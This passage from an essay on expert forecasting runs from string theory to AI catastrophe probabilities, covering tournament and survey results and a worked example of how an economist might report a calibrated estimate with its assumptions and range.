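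That reply makes past success important. For decades, physicists thought that only the Higgs mechanism could explain certain facts about particles, and in 2012 they found the Higgs boson. But Newton's theory of gravity had no serious rival when Le Verrier worked on Mercury's orbit in 1859, and it was false. Nobody has counted how often theories without rivals have survived. Such a count would help show how far to trust the argument, as a calibration record does for a forecaster. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) describes two supporting arguments, one from this kind of past success and one from a theory's ability to explain things it was not designed to explain. It reports Dawid's view that a theory needs at least two of the three arguments to gain much support.

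The physicist Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival approach called loop quantum gravity, denies the premise in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016). He argues that string theory has alternatives and that negative experimental results have lowered its probability dramatically. The Large Hadron Collider, for instance, has not found the extra "supersymmetric" particles that many string theorists had hoped for. How much this matters depends on how strongly the theory led people to expect them. Suppose the collider had a 90 percent chance of finding the particles if string theory is right and a 10 percent chance otherwise. Finding none then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. If the 90 percent is changed to 20 percent, the ratio is 0.89 and the result barely changes the probability. String theory doesn't fix the energy at which the particles should appear, so 20 percent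 may be closer to the truth.

People can easily overestimate how much physicists agree on questions like this. For *Big Mysteries Survey*, Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026) asked 1,675 people, mostly readers of the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine* and members of the society, about open questions in physics, including quantum gravity. Several positions often described as the consensus had only a narrow majority or no majority. Anyone online could take the survey, so it is weak evidence about what specialists think.

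### Will AI cause a catastrophe?

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether argument could bring forecasters' views on AI closer together. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results of its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2023. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, as well as "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. Participants tried to persuade one another and could win money for doing so. The median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent.

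The gap over AI was wider, and argument didn't close it. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the institute's conclusion that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. A follow-up study found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

Later surveys have asked other people about different events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a figure from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters and published the panel's answers about catastrophe in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

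| Asked in | Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Tournament | AI kills over 10 percent of people within five years, by 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.1% |
| 2022 | Tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2026 | Metaculus users | AI causes extinction, or nearly, by 2100 | Mean about 3% |
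| 2026 | Panel's experts | AI kills over 10 percent of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

These answers don't show whether the gap has closed. The institute's 2026 summary gives catastrophe figures for the experts but not for the superforecasters. For a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert put the chance at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70. So the groups now roughly agree that AI will probably do serious harm, but they could still disagree about whether it might kill hundreds of millions of people. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact in the previous nine months.

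Narayanan and Kapoor thought that anyone who gave these numbers any weight should prefer the superforecasters', since experts on a subject often forecast worse than trained forecasters. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that, for advances in AI that did happen, superforecasters in the tournament had given an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent, which favors the experts. This isn't conclusive, because it leaves out the advances that didn't happen. Someone who gave 90 percent to every possible advance would look even better by this measure.

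The disagreement among experts is larger than the medians suggest. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) begins with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 99 percent, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at practically zero. Its survey found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. It also found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. An expert's belief about whether AI is a tool or an agent works like an auxiliary hypothesis. The first camp would see a more capable model as a better tool, while the second would see a more dangerous agent, so the same evidence could increase their disagreement.

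The word "catastrophe" also covers very different events. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, describes a study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI and gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one would be over 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But the experts counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and one disaster could fall under several kinds of risk, so the 85 percent figure isn't comparable to a forecast about the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

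### What should an expert report?

What a reader needs to know about a number like these depends on how she will use it. She needs a claim that somebody can check if she wants to score it later, a probability if she wants to act on it, and a range if she wants to know how far to trust it. She needs the strength of the evidence apart from the expert's prior to combine the number with her own opinion, and she needs to know whether it already includes other experts' numbers before she combines it with them. If she rejects an assumption, she needs to know which part of the number depends on it. If she is deciding whether to wait, she needs to know what would change the number.

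Suppose a government asks an economist how likely a catastrophe from AI is. She has a credence of 0.3 that AI will match or surpass the best people at most tasks by 2030. For simplicity, she treats everything else as slow progress. She adopts the panel's figures of 10 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow:

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%

If her credence in rapid progress were 0.1, the result would be 2.8 percent, and if it were 0.6, it would be 6.8 percent. Her report could look like this:

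| Item | What she writes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claim | By 2100, AI directly causes the deaths of over 10 percent of people within five years | Leaves out a permanent loss of human control in which few people die |
| Credence and range | About 4 percent, range 3 to 7 | Readers can quote whichever end suits them |
| Main evidence | Recent progress in AI, with a likelihood ratio of 2 for rapid progress and about 1.3 for catastrophe | Takes the most work and looks more exact than it is |
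| Main assumptions | The 10 and 2 percent figures, and that governments do about as much to prevent a catastrophe as they do now | Covers only what she has thought of |
| What would change it | Up to 10 percent if progress is rapid by 2030, down to 2 percent if it is slow | Commits her in public to changing her mind |
| Others' views | The 10 and 2 percent are the panel's. Her own figures, 6 and 1, would give 2.5 percent | Makes her look less authoritative |

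The evidence row has two ratios because the evidence affects her probability of catastrophe only through the speed of progress. A ratio of 2 raised her credence in rapid progress from about 18 to 30 percent. That raised her probability of catastrophe only from 3.4 to 4.4 percent, a ratio of 1.3. Even if she became certain that progress will be rapid, her probability of catastrophe would be only 10 percent. To change her mind by much more, someone would have to argue about what happens after AI becomes very capable, which is also where the two camps disagree.

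The assumption about governments is easy to miss. One commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used asteroids as an analogy. If we were sure to deflect any asteroid that threatened us, the probability of a disaster would be close to zero, but we would be foolish to stop looking for asteroids. Similarly, a low probability of catastrophe from AI may already reflect the precautions that a reader hopes to cancel because the probability is low.

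Making a claim checkable can also change what it means. In 2024 Metaculus users gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The institute's panel gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

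The economist can't be scored on her main claim before 2100, so she could add a forecast that somebody can check sooner. The panel's experts gave a 62 percent chance that the smaller harm event will happen by 2050, and a 25 percent chance that it will happen by 2031 if it does, which implies about a 16 percent chance by 2031. A good record on questions like this would be some evidence that she understands how AI fails, but much weaker evidence that she is right about a disaster a million times as large.

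A full report takes days to write and several minutes to read, so it makes sense when a government is about to make an expensive decision based on one number. A doctor treating a sore throat can say "about 95 percent" and wait for the culture results.
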